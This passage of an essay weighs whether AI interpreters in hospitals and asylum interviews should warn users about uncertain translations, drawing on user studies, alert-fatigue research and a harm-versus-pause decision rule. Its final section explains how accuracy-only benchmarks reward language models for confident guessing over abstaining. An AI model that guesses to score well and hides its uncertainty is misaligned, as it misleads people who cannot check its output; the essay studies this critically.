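Mehandru and colleagues may have affected how cautious the doctors were by telling them to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore the risk of lawsuits. A newer estimator would probably produce better labels. The researchers suggest combining labels with back-translations, which seems sensible, but they didn't test it.

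### Four kinds of feedback on Spanish translations

Ki and colleagues analysed answers from 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of which were good and half of which needed correction. They decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback: coloured highlights on suspect Spanish words, a short explanation by a language model, a back-translation into English, or a table of questions answered from both the original and the back-translation.

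| Feedback | Right decisions before feedback | Right decisions after feedback | After feedback: good translations accepted | After feedback: bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

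Without feedback, participants accepted 73.3% of the good translations and held back 50.9% of the bad ones, which is about how many bad ones they would have caught by guessing. Even participants given question-and-answer tables would have shared almost a third of the bad translations.

People who saw the tables had the highest final accuracy, but they were already more accurate before they saw any. Back-translation improved accuracy slightly more (11.3 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the tables), and the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that comparing two English texts helps people, but weak evidence that a table is the best way to present them.

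Back-translation raised the overall score here but not in the study of doctors. The materials may explain the difference. Ki and colleagues used fairly plain public announcements, and researchers had planted the faults, usually by changing or removing something important. Such faults tend to show up in a back-translation, and a good translation of a plain sentence produces a back-translation much like the original.

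Highlights helped least, and their effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The highlights marked Spanish words, which the participants couldn't read. One participant called them "useless" because they didn't show what the marked words meant.

A developer could mark the English instead. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (2025) describes a tool that does this for English-to-German translation. For each English word, it calculates how much small changes in the model's representation of that word affect the probability of the whole translation. It then highlights the words with the largest effect and suggests alternatives. Deng and colleagues cite a case in which Google Translate turned "hold the kidney medicine" into an instruction in Chinese to "keep taking" it. If a similar tool highlighted "hold", a doctor could change it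 to "stop taking".

Participants' opinions were again an unreliable guide to which feedback helped. They rated the explanations 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as the tables. But after reading an explanation, people changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, more than with any other feedback. A language model can explain fluently why a bad translation is fine, and someone who doesn't know Spanish can't dispute the explanation.

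### Feedback on translated speech

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) used French recordings and their English machine translations. The 45 participants could accept each translated sentence or give up points for a professional translation. A program then used the resulting text to answer a question. Participants earned points if it answered correctly and lost points if it didn't.

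One group saw highlights on suspect words. The program answered 70.0% of questions correctly for this group, compared with 64.6% for the group without help. But the highlights group had the lowest scores, an average of 38.5 points against 46.9, because they tended to request a professional translation of anything highlighted. In a hospital, each request would be a call to a human interpreter. The game's penalty for requests was arbitrary, though, and a hospital might gladly accept more calls in exchange for fewer mistakes. The highlighting program also had the correct English text of each recording, which a live system wouldn't have.

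Another group saw a transcript of the French. It seemed to help people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 with it and 30.0 without help. It didn't help those with only basic French, who averaged 34.0 with it and 39.6 without. These groups had only four to six members, so the averages are unreliable, but it makes sense that a transcript is little use to someone who can't read it. Participants with basic French, who are the most like a doctor who knows no Tigrinya, also didn't improve with practice, whereas the others learned to spot the system's typical mistakes.

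*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people receiving a translation understood it. 174 English speakers recorded requests about health and everyday matters, which four systems translated into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about what they had read, and bilingual checkers marked their answers. The English speakers rated how usable the translation was on a five-point scale, before and after learning how the Portuguese speakers had done.

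After seeing the results, White Americans lowered their average rating from 4.06 to 3.87, Black Americans from 3.68 to 3.48, and native Hindi speakers from 3.76 to 3.35. Bilingual checkers had judged the translations of the Hindi speakers' requests to be the worst. Yet before they saw the results, Hindi speakers rated their translations slightly higher than Black Americans rated theirs. They could not have known that the systems handled their accents less well until someone showed them what the reader had misunderstood.

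Final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of correct answers (0.63) than with the checkers' overall quality scores (0.56), although the participants had seen both. This favors warnings about specific facts, such as a dose, over general scores. But the speakers read prepared texts in quiet rooms rather than having conversations, and they gave their ratings six days later on average.

### When no warning appears

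If an interpreter warns about some translations, people will naturally assume that the others are safe. How safe those are depends on how many errors the interpreter's detector misses, which may vary a lot by language.

Suppose a system produces 200 renderings in Spanish, of which 10 are faulty, and 200 in Tigrinya, of which 40 are faulty. The detector catches eight of the faulty Spanish renderings but only 10 of the faulty Tigrinya ones. In both languages it also flags 10% of the good renderings. (These numbers are invented.)

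| | Spanish | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 27 | 26 |
| Renderings without a warning | 173 | 174 |
| Faulty renderings without a warning | 2 | 30 |
| Share of unflagged renderings that are faulty | 1% | 17% |

A doctor would see about as many warnings in Tigrinya as in Spanish and might conclude that the system worked about equally well in both. She could rely on a Spanish translation that carried no warning, but about one in six Tigrinya translations without a warning would be wrong.

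Telling people that no errors were found could make this worse. When Ki and colleagues' highlighting program found nothing, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors". Before seeing any feedback, people in the highlights group correctly decided to hold back a bad translation 83 times. After seeing the feedback, they decided to share it in 16 of those cases. Some of them may have been reacting to that message, but Ki and colleagues don't give separate figures for it.

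Feedback can also raise trust just by being present. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which extra information made people trust a system more, even when it indicated that the system might be wrong. In one, back-translations made people more confident in translations without helping them identify the bad ones.

A developer can reduce false reassurance by never displaying "no errors found" and by showing how many errors the detector caught in tests in the patient's language. If nobody has tested the detector in Tigrinya, the screen should show that from the start of the appointment.

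### Warnings that people stop reading

For decades, hospital prescribing software has alerted doctors to allergies and to medicines that may be harmful together, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the healthcare system, with a median of 87%. The more alerts appeared during an encounter, the less attention clinicians gave to each. One hospital withdrew a system that had produced an average of 48 alerts per admission after reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant.

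In a survey described in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing prescription alerts unread. Although 76% found alerts helpful, 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of them. The researchers then removed two kinds of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and found no significant change in what doctors prescribed, so those alerts probably had little effect.

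People may also dismiss the alerts that matter. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. In the Spanish example above, eight of the 27 warnings were right. A doctor who dismissed 87% of the warnings without checking would, on average, act on only about one of the eight correct ones.

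Dismissing an alert isn't always a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one or she knows of an exception. A doctor who has prescribed the same two drugs to a patient for years has good reason to dismiss an interaction alert. She rarely has such a reason to dismiss a warning about a Tigrinya translation, because she can't judge the translation herself. This might make her take interpreter warnings more seriously than drug alerts, or she might find them easier to ignore, since she would never see which ones had been right.

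An AI interpreter could easily produce more warnings than the system the hospital withdrew. If it flagged 40% of its translations, the share Du and colleagues' results suggest for Tamil, it would produce 80 warnings in a consultation of 200 utterances.

The usual advice is to grade warnings by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt. An interpreter could stop the conversation over a doubtful dose but only underline a doubtful adjective. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that graded alerts have proved feasible in single hospitals. It also describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and nurses on the busiest wards may both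 get more alerts and be more tired.

### How people read a hedge

A warning can also be a hedge, such as "I think" or "probably", and people treat hedges differently from one language to another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, 30 in each language, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between individuals can't explain the results.

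Participants relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English after every expression of confidence, including weak ones like "I think". Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedging is so common in Japanese that people don't take it as a sign of real doubt. In French and German, weak hedges had about the same effect as in English.

Language models also hedged more in Japanese, but Japanese speakers discounted hedges enough to cancel the benefit. In GPT-4o's Japanese answers, 59% of the expressions of confidence were weak, whereas in English nearly all were moderate or strong. The study tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024, so its figures on how models hedge are out of date. Its findings about people may have lasted better, since participants saw only a few words of each reply, though people have had two more years to get used to chatbots.

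Participants relied most on plain answers with no statement of confidence, such as "The answer is", even more than on answers that expressed certainty. This is another reason to worry about a translation without a warning, because it sounds just like a plain answer.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what hedges meant to them. For each of 80 answers, between seven and ten people per language gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI's wording seemed to convey. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, so even a single reader takes a hedge to cover a wide range of probabilities. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities than the others to the weakest hedges, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to the strongest. However,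 a language model wrote the answers in every language, so its word choice may explain part of the difference.

The two studies seem to disagree about Japanese because they measured different things. One measured how sure an AI sounds, and speakers attached lower probabilities to confident statements. The other measured whether people act on the AI's answer, and they relied on confident statements more than they did in English. Someone may hear "I think" as a sign of doubt, or as mere politeness, and still not look up the answer. To find out whether a warning works, a developer has to observe what people do after they hear it, and can't just ask them what it means.

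### A warning in the patient's language

The patient needs warnings in her own language, and the system may mistranslate them too. If it drops the "not" from "I am not sure that the dose is right", the patient hears that the dose is right. The doctor sees the correct warning in English and assumes the patient heard the same one.

Recordings by professional translators would prevent that error. But a translator can't look up how much doubt a Tigrinya speaker will hear in a phrase. Both studies of hedges covered only languages with plentiful data, and neither offers a way to predict whether a Tigrinya hedge would work like an English one or a Japanese one.

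A warning that requests an action depends less on how people interpret doubt. A patient who is told "Please ask the doctor to say the dose again" knows what to do, whether she thinks the chance of an error is 10% or 50%. But some patients may be reluctant to question a doctor, and an asylum applicant may fear that asking an official to repeat himself will look evasive. For them, it would be better if the system asked the doctor or official directly and told the patient or applicant that it was doing so.

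The forms of feedback that work for English speakers can't be reused unchanged for patients who speak another language. When a doctor speaks English, the back-translation is also in English, so a patient who speaks only Tigrinya can't understand it. Ki and colleagues note that explanations for people reading the translation would have to be in their language, and that the question-and-answer tables would need redesigning. Highlights helped English speakers least, but they might suit patients better if there is a screen and the patient can read Tigrinya, because the patient could then ask about a highlighted word.

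The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed often checked understanding by asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words. With an AI interpreter, the patient's answer goes back through the same system, which may make the same mistake in reverse and so hide it. A doctor can partly avoid this by asking the patient to point out, using the actual packet, which tablets she will take and how many, because gestures don't need translating.

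None of these studies tested a low-resource language, warnings during a live conversation, or how a patient or asylum applicant decides whether to trust an interpreter. They covered Chinese, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and most participants were English speakers at a screen with time to think. In an asylum interview, a warning might even harm the applicant if the official treated it as a reason to doubt her instead of the translation. Nobody seems to have tested that either, though it bears on whether interpreters should have a duty to warn.

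Researchers could test this with staged consultations between English-speaking doctors and Tigrinya-speaking volunteers. They would plant known errors in the translations and randomly assign each pair to no warnings, warnings for the doctor only, or warnings for both. They would count how many errors each pair corrected and measure how much time it spent on translations that were already correct. They would need about 93 planted errors in each group to reliably detect an improvement from 50% of errors corrected to 70%, and more in practice, because a pair that misses one warning will probably miss the next.

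## Arguments for and against disclosure

Nobody has run an experiment like that, so hospitals and governments have to decide whether AI interpreters should disclose doubt without knowing how well warnings work in a live conversation. The basic case for disclosure has four premises:

1. People who rely on an AI interpreter usually can't check its renderings.
2. The system has some information about how likely a rendering is to be wrong.
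3. People can act on that information, for example by repeating a sentence.
4. Acting on it prevents more harm than it causes.

Therefore, the system should disclose it.

If the premises are true, disclosure is better than silence, but a human interpreter or a well-chosen question might be better still, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Each premise can also be disputed.

### Checking with the original on screen

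Without warnings, a doctor can still read a transcript of her own words, look at a back-translation and ask the patient to repeat the plan. One might argue that if the product gives her those tools, she can judge the translation herself.

People who can see both texts may not notice what a translation leaves out. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people original texts beside their translations. Some translations were easy to read but left things out, and others kept more of the original. Participants rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. One overall rating is a crude measure, and some participants may have noticed the gaps and still preferred the easier text. A doctor checking a dose also has a narrower task than these readers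 did, but a consent discussion can be as hard to follow as philosophy, especially for a frightened patient.

A doctor also doesn't have time to study 200 back-translations in one appointment, but she could use warnings to choose which ones to read.

People who know both languages can check an AI interpreter's translation themselves, so they may have less need for warnings about uncertainty. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) reports interviews with 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients use American health care. One of them, a medical student, thought that AI translation really only works for bilingual people, who can correct it. A bilingual nurse might find warnings a nuisance, so a product could let her turn them off.

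### A weak signal in a rare language

The case for disclosure assumes that the system has useful information. That assumption is weakest in the languages where the information is most needed, because detectors work less reliably where data is scarce. Lopez Vera goes further, writing that translation models aren't designed to detect when they are likely to fail.

That is too strong as a claim about what is possible, since token probabilities and repeated sampling do better than chance in the languages researchers have tested. But it may be true of a particular product in Tigrinya, and if that product's flags are no better than chance, they are useless to the doctor.

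Even then, the developer knows something about the language as a whole, if only that it has never tested the system in Tigrinya. So the premise nearly always holds for the language, but it holds for individual renderings only if someone has shown that the detector works in that language.

### What a user can do about a warning

A person who believes a warning may still be unable to act on it. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* points out that someone who learns from a back-translation that a rendering is wrong has no straightforward way to steer the system towards a correct one. Someone who doesn't know Tigrinya, for example, can't edit the translation herself. Patients may be even less able to act. A home visitor interviewed for *Designing Beyond Language* described families who treat both the doctor and the translator as authorities,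 nod throughout the appointment and leave without having understood.

The doctor can edit her own English, though, and a warning that points to the doubtful word makes this much easier. Some evidence suggests that people change what they say when warned. In *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication*, Li, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) collected 1,860 responses from English, Chinese and Japanese speakers, who chatted with a scripted foreign partner and chose their replies from a list. About 70% rated mistranslation warnings as helpful, and about 75% chose different replies when they saw them.

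These figures probably overstate how effective the warnings are. Li and colleagues deliberately made the mistranslations terrible, partly by running them through Google Translate twenty times, and every warning was correct. The 75% includes people whose chats had already diverged, which made a direct comparison impossible. A different reply also isn't necessarily a better one. The study shows only that people will respond to a warning they have reason to believe.

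When a patient defers to the doctor, the system can ask the doctor to rephrase.

### Harm from warnings, and cover for the hospital

Warnings about uncertainty take time, and people who get too many start to ignore them all. Warnings may also make an official doubt the speaker. Whether they prevent more harm than they cause depends on how many the system gives and what they are about.

Another objection is political. A hospital might use warnings to justify replacing interpreters with software, then blame doctors who continued after a warning appeared. Lopez Vera fears that routine AI interpreting would normalise a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak English. In asylum cases, governments can similarly attribute mistakes to the limitations of technology supplied by private companies instead of to their own decision to use it, according to an article from the Lowy Institute,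 an Australian think tank.

This is a good reason to distrust an institution whose only safeguard is warnings, but a weaker reason to withhold them, because a hospital can also replace interpreters with software that gives no warnings, and many would find that cheaper. If the system records its warnings, patients' lawyers can find out how often staff ignored them and how often the hospital failed to provide an interpreter, which would make it harder to blame one doctor for the hospital's staffing decision.

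### A patient's right to know

The four premises concern harm. A person may also be entitled to know how reliable an interpreter is even if knowing would change nothing.

Suppose a Tigrinya-speaking woman agrees to surgery through an AI interpreter. The interpreter happens to translate everything correctly, and she would have agreed anyway, so nobody is worse off. Later she learns that the system gets one in ten explanations of surgery wrong in her language, and that the surgeon knew. She can reasonably complain that she thought she was deciding based on what the surgeon had said, when it was partly luck that the translation was correct.

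One argument against disclosure is that people already rely on imperfect channels, such as telephone lines, without being told the error rate. But people can usually hear when a telephone line is bad. A patient needs to know only about faults that a reasonable person would want to consider. These surely include a one in ten chance that the explanation was wrong, but probably not a one in a million chance.

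A harder objection is that consent means little without an alternative. If nobody in the hospital speaks Tigrinya, the patient must use the machine or go without an interpreter. But she can still decide whether to sign today, whether to call a cousin who speaks English, and how much to reveal. Mao and colleagues found that people who trusted a translation system more were also more willing to give it personal information, including details of their finances and relationships. A patient who learns that the system is unreliable may therefore keep a symptom to herself, which could harm her. People who argue for disclosure on grounds of consent accept that risk because the decision is hers.

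This argument supports a different kind of disclosure from the argument about harm. The patient needs to be told at the start, in her own language, how well the system has performed in tests, and reminded of this before she agrees to anything important, but she doesn't need a warning about every uncertain word.

An asylum applicant's claim to disclosure is closer to a right to answer the evidence than to a right to consent, because she can hardly decline the interview. An official will judge her by English sentences that she can't read, and she can't dispute them unless she knows they may differ from what she said.

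### When a warning is worth the pause

The argument about harm leads to a simple decision rule. Warn when

p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that a rendering contains a critical error, d is the share of such errors that a warning lets people catch, H is the harm from an uncaught error, and C is the harm from pausing. H and C must be in the same units.

Suppose H is 1,000, d is 0.6 and C is 5. The system should warn when p is above 5 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.8%, so it should interrupt even when the chance of a critical error is only 1%. When p is at the threshold, about 119 of every 120 warnings would be false alarms, so "This is probably wrong" would be untrue. "Please confirm the dose" would be accurate and more useful.

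With these numbers, one critical error is as bad as 200 pauses. If each pause takes 15 seconds, 200 pauses take 50 minutes, and most people would give up more than that to prevent an overdose. Raising H to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.08%, and the system might then flag nearly everything. The doctor would stop paying attention to the flags, d would fall, and the threshold would rise again. So a developer can't measure d once and treat it as fixed.

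The rule also requires an accurate p. Suppose the system reports a 0.5% chance of a critical error. The expected benefit of a warning is 0.005 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 3 units, which is less than the 5 units of harm the warning itself causes, so the system gives no warning. If the true chance is 2%, the expected benefit is actually 12 units. Over 1,000 such renderings, there would be 20 critical errors instead of the expected five. Warnings would have caught 12 of them, preventing 12,000 units of harm and causing 5,000, so people are 7,000 units worse off without the warnings.

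Overstating the risk does less damage than understating it. If the system reports 2% and the truth is 0.5%, each warning causes a loss of 5 and prevents a loss of 3. The net loss is 2, compared with 7 for the opposite mistake. With these numbers, a developer who is unsure about calibration should lean towards warning. If the system reports 0.5% but there is a one in four chance that the truth is 2%, the average risk is 0.875%, which is just enough to justify a warning.

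It is better to test the critical error rate than to guess it. In 500 marked Tigrinya renderings, a developer would expect about ten critical errors if the rate was 2%, but only two or three if it was 0.5%. If the system consistently understated the risk by a factor of four, the developer could correct for this by lowering the threshold from a reported 0.8% to 0.2%, without changing the confidence estimates.

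### When a warning makes an official doubt the speaker

Asylum interviews are the hardest case for disclosure, because the official is deciding whether to believe the applicant. If a screen shows "low confidence" beside her account of an arrest, the official may doubt the account itself, although the label applies only to the translation.

People do blame a speaker for faults in the channel. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman et al., 2021) reports three experiments in which 593 people listened to recorded witnesses. When the sound was poor, listeners rated witnesses as less credible, reliable and trustworthy. They also gave the evidence less weight in judging guilt, even when the researchers controlled for their memory of the key facts. Bild and colleagues explain that people notice when something is hard to process but often don't notice why, and tend to blame the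 content.

Labelling a translation as machine-made can change how people judge it. Asscher and Glikson (2021), in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, gave 284 people a translation made for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. The text was identical, but those who thought a machine had produced it rated it as less accurate and less likely to help him than those who thought a person had. They also had a stronger wish to change his message. Although they were judging the translation rather than the worker, their judgement would still have harmed him.

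Labels may sometimes protect the speaker. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) found that people drew weaker conclusions about a sender's character from messages labelled as AI-assisted. With the label, a sender who apologised seemed less warm, but one who blamed someone also seemed less cold. If this carries over to interpreting, an applicant whose grief comes through well might lose some sympathy, while one whose English version sounds curt or evasive would benefit.

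An applicant may not get a fair hearing without warnings either. Kendro (2026) found that people judged eyewitness statements by second-language speakers less favourably than those by native speakers, even when they weren't told who the witnesses were. The difference remained after accounting for vocabulary. A clumsy machine translation could put an applicant at the same disadvantage, and an official who sees no warning has less reason to attribute the awkward wording to the translation. Some participants in Li and colleagues' study said warnings had helped them recognise odd phrases as translation errors rather than humour or slang.

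The decision rule can include this harm. Suppose each warning has a 1% chance of causing a claim to be wrongly rejected, and a wrongful rejection does 1,000 units of harm. Each warning then does an extra 10 units of harm on average, which raises C from 5 to 15 and the threshold from 0.8% to 2.5%. If better wording cut the chance to 0.1%, C would be 6 and the threshold 1%.

The warning should therefore make clear that the doubt is about the machine's translation. "The interpreter may have mistranslated the word for the relative" is better than "low confidence". Better still, the system can ask the applicant which relative she meant before it shows the official a doubtful answer. Since even a small discrepancy can count against an applicant in the United States, a rule should bar officials from using a flagged passage against her until a qualified person has checked the recording.

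### Emergencies, and nights when nobody answers

A pause does more harm in an emergency. If a patient is bleeding heavily and C, the harm from a pause, is 200 instead of 5, the threshold for a warning rises from 0.8% to 33%, and the system should stay silent about most doubts. But errors can also do more harm. For a question about allergies, H, the harm from an error, might be 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 3.3%. It would therefore be a mistake to switch off all warnings in the emergency department.

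An AI interpreter can disclose uncertainty without stopping the conversation. For example, it can play its translation immediately and show "Allergy answer uncertain" on the doctor's screen. The doctor can then start the treatment that doesn't depend on the answer, and ask again before giving penicillin.

Sometimes there is no human interpreter to call, as the staff at Contra Costa Health found with patients in labour. A warning is then less useful, but the doctor can still respond to it by using shorter sentences, pointing to the part of the body, choosing a drug that is safe whichever answer the patient gave, or postponing a decision that can wait until morning. If these steps catch 20% of critical errors instead of 60%, the threshold for warning rises to 2.5%, so the system should warn only about more serious doubts.

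The people interviewed for *Designing Beyond Language* agreed that AI could fill in when no interpreter was available. Lopez Vera accepts AI as a supplement in that situation but objects to making it the routine replacement. These uses can be hard to tell apart, because a hospital that doesn't hire a Tigrinya interpreter will never have one available. A monthly count of warnings by language and of failed searches for an interpreter would show managers and regulators whether AI had become the routine replacement.

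### Warnings all day in some languages

A Spanish speaker might hear two or three warnings in an appointment, while a Tigrinya speaker might hear eighty. If each warning takes 15 seconds, eighty take 20 minutes, which may be the whole appointment.

Suppose 80 renderings in a Tigrinya consultation are above the threshold, and 10 of them have an 8% chance of a critical error while the other 70 have a 1% chance. The results below use the earlier values of H, d and C.

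| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost of pauses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about all 80, and people catch 60% of errors | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| Warn about the riskiest ten, and people catch 60% | 480 | 50 | 430 |
| Warn about all 80, and people catch 20% because they stop paying attention | 300 | 400 | −100 |

An interpreter that applies the rule to each rendering separately will give all eighty warnings. But if so many warnings make the doctor stop listening, eighty are worse than none, and ten would be much better. The developer therefore has to choose warnings for the conversation as a whole.

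Limiting the system to ten warnings isn't fair to the Tigrinya speaker either, because almost half of the expected errors are in the 70 renderings that the system no longer flags. She gets more interruptions than the Spanish speaker if every language has the same threshold, and more undetected errors if the number of warnings is capped. No setting removes both disadvantages while the system is worse in Tigrinya. The hospital can shift some of the burden away from her, though, by booking longer appointments for Tigrinya speakers and giving them priority when a human interpreter is free.

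Constant warnings could also push patients into a language they speak less well. According to *Designing Beyond Language*, patients from Guatemala who speak Mayan languages often ask for Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to get, although misunderstandings inevitably follow. Warnings measure doubt about the translation, not the patient's fluency, so if an AI interpreter warned constantly in Q'anjob'al and hardly ever in Spanish, staff might conclude that the appointment would go better in Spanish. The translations would be more accurate, but the patient would understand less of them.

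### Asking, reviewing or refusing

A system that detects a likely error could also ask a specific question, send the translation to a human reviewer, or refuse to translate. This table compares the options using invented costs. The expected total is the harm from the remaining errors plus the cost of the response, with H still at 1,000.

| Response | Critical errors prevented | Cost of response | Expected total if the risk is 2% | Expected total if the risk is 20% |
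|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0% | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Warn | 60% | 5 | 13 | 85 |
| Ask a specific question | 90% | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| Have a person check | 95% | 50 | 51 | 60 |
| Refuse, with no interpreter available | 100% | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The system should usually ask a clarifying question when it can. "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" takes no longer than a warning, makes the doubt clear, and lets the speaker resolve it. But the system can ask such a question only if it can identify the possible meanings. If it has learned the wrong Tigrinya word for "tablet", or detects only that something in a sentence is unusual, it can give a warning at most.

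A human check is better than a warning when the risk exceeds about 13%, if someone is available at that cost. Developers already offer versions of this check. Haynes reports that Opalite Health sorts content into three levels of risk and automatically flags the upper two for human review, and that staff can correct translations during the conversation. No Barrier runs automatic safety checks and can escalate to a human interpreter. Opalite's levels depend on how urgent, complex or sensitive the conversation is, so they reflect how much harm an error could do more than how likely an error is. A routine reminder in a language the system handles badly could still count as low risk.

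Review works best for documents in common languages. According to Haynes, AI drafts cut the time interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles spend on discharge instructions from about two hours to five or ten minutes. But most of those patients speak Spanish, and the hospital employs people who can check the Spanish drafts. A hospital that couldn't find a Tigrinya interpreter may also have no one to review an AI's Tigrinya.

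Refusal makes sense when waiting does little harm. A system could decline to interpret a consent discussion for an operation three weeks away and tell the surgeon to book a human interpreter. When no interpreter is available and the decision must be made tonight, refusal does far more harm, and in this example a warning is better than refusal if the risk is below about 74%.

Interpreters and refugee groups mostly argue for using human interpreters and translators rather than for better warnings from AI. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare*, sent to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in 2025, argues that AI can't currently match a qualified interpreter's cultural understanding and ethical judgement. It asks for federal guidelines on when machine translation is appropriate and when a human is necessary.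 Respond Crisis Translation calls human translators irreplaceable and quotes one translator, Muhammed Yaseen, who estimates, without published data, that relying on machine translation would make at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications incorrect. The Lowy Institute article calls for mandatory safeguards that preserve human oversight.

These groups are right that a warning is a poor substitute for an available interpreter. Their proposals do less for a patient whose language no agency covers. A government could adopt both positions by requiring human interpreters for consent and asylum interviews, and requiring warnings from any AI system that staff use when they can't get an interpreter.

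### Who should get the warning

The simplest design shows warnings only to the doctor or official, who controls the conversation and can call a human interpreter or postpone a decision. The patient may be ill, frightened or unable to read, and a stream of alerts could make things worse for her.

If the interpreter tells only the official about its uncertainty, the official won't always have a reason to act. A police officer who wants to search a car may prefer not to learn that his question was unclear. The patient or suspect, who would suffer from the mistake, might insist on clearing it up if told. Telling only the official also does not address the consent argument, because the person who has to consent isn't told.

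In an asylum interview, a warning shown only to the official could harm the applicant. The official could discount a passage because of it, and the applicant, unaware of the warning, couldn't explain what she had meant. Anything that might count against her should appear in her language as well as the official's, and stay in the record for her lawyer.

The speaker and listener may need different messages. When the doubt concerns what the speaker said or meant, they can usually resolve it, so the system should ask them first and briefly tell the listener why there is a pause. The listener needs no further warning if the answer settles the doubt, but otherwise both should be told which part remains uncertain. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 60% of participants found warnings helpful both for messages they had sent and for messages they had received.

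An interviewee in *Designing Beyond Language* suggested a screen that follows the conversation and picks out things the patient might find confusing, so she can get an explanation without interrupting or admitting she is lost. A similar screen could let her tap a doubtful sentence to hear it again in different words. For a patient who can't read, the system could play a recorded question instead.

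The system could also disclose its uncertainty to a remote reviewer, like those who watch conversations through Opalite's portal. A reviewer who knows Tigrinya can correct a translation before anyone acts on it, which neither the doctor nor the patient can do. If she corrects it silently, she prevents the harm, but the patient still doesn't know how often the system needed correcting. The patient should at least learn at the start that someone is listening and why, because the system makes errors and because a stranger is hearing her medical history.

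## Training models to hedge truthfully

A warning to a doctor, a patient or a remote reviewer has to reflect how uncertain the system actually is. The usual ways of training language models discourage truthful estimates of uncertainty. Researchers have found ways to reward such estimates, but have tested these methods mostly on maths problems and factual questions.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a student should never leave a blank. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance.

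OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The other, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone, but it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority grade this way. Developers use the scores to choose training data and methods, so the tests influence how models behave. Translation tests usually have the same problem. They score the translation, so a system that asked "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" would get a low mark, as if it had translated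 badly.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and abstaining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They tried this on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But a model told the penalty can still misjudge its own accuracy. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

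Some errors originate earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate at this stage on facts that follow no pattern should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Word meanings are largely arbitrary too, so a model is likely to make a confident mistake on a Tigrinya medical term that appears only once in its training data.

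### How raters and rewards discourage hedges

Developers then often train models on human preferences. People choose between two replies, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

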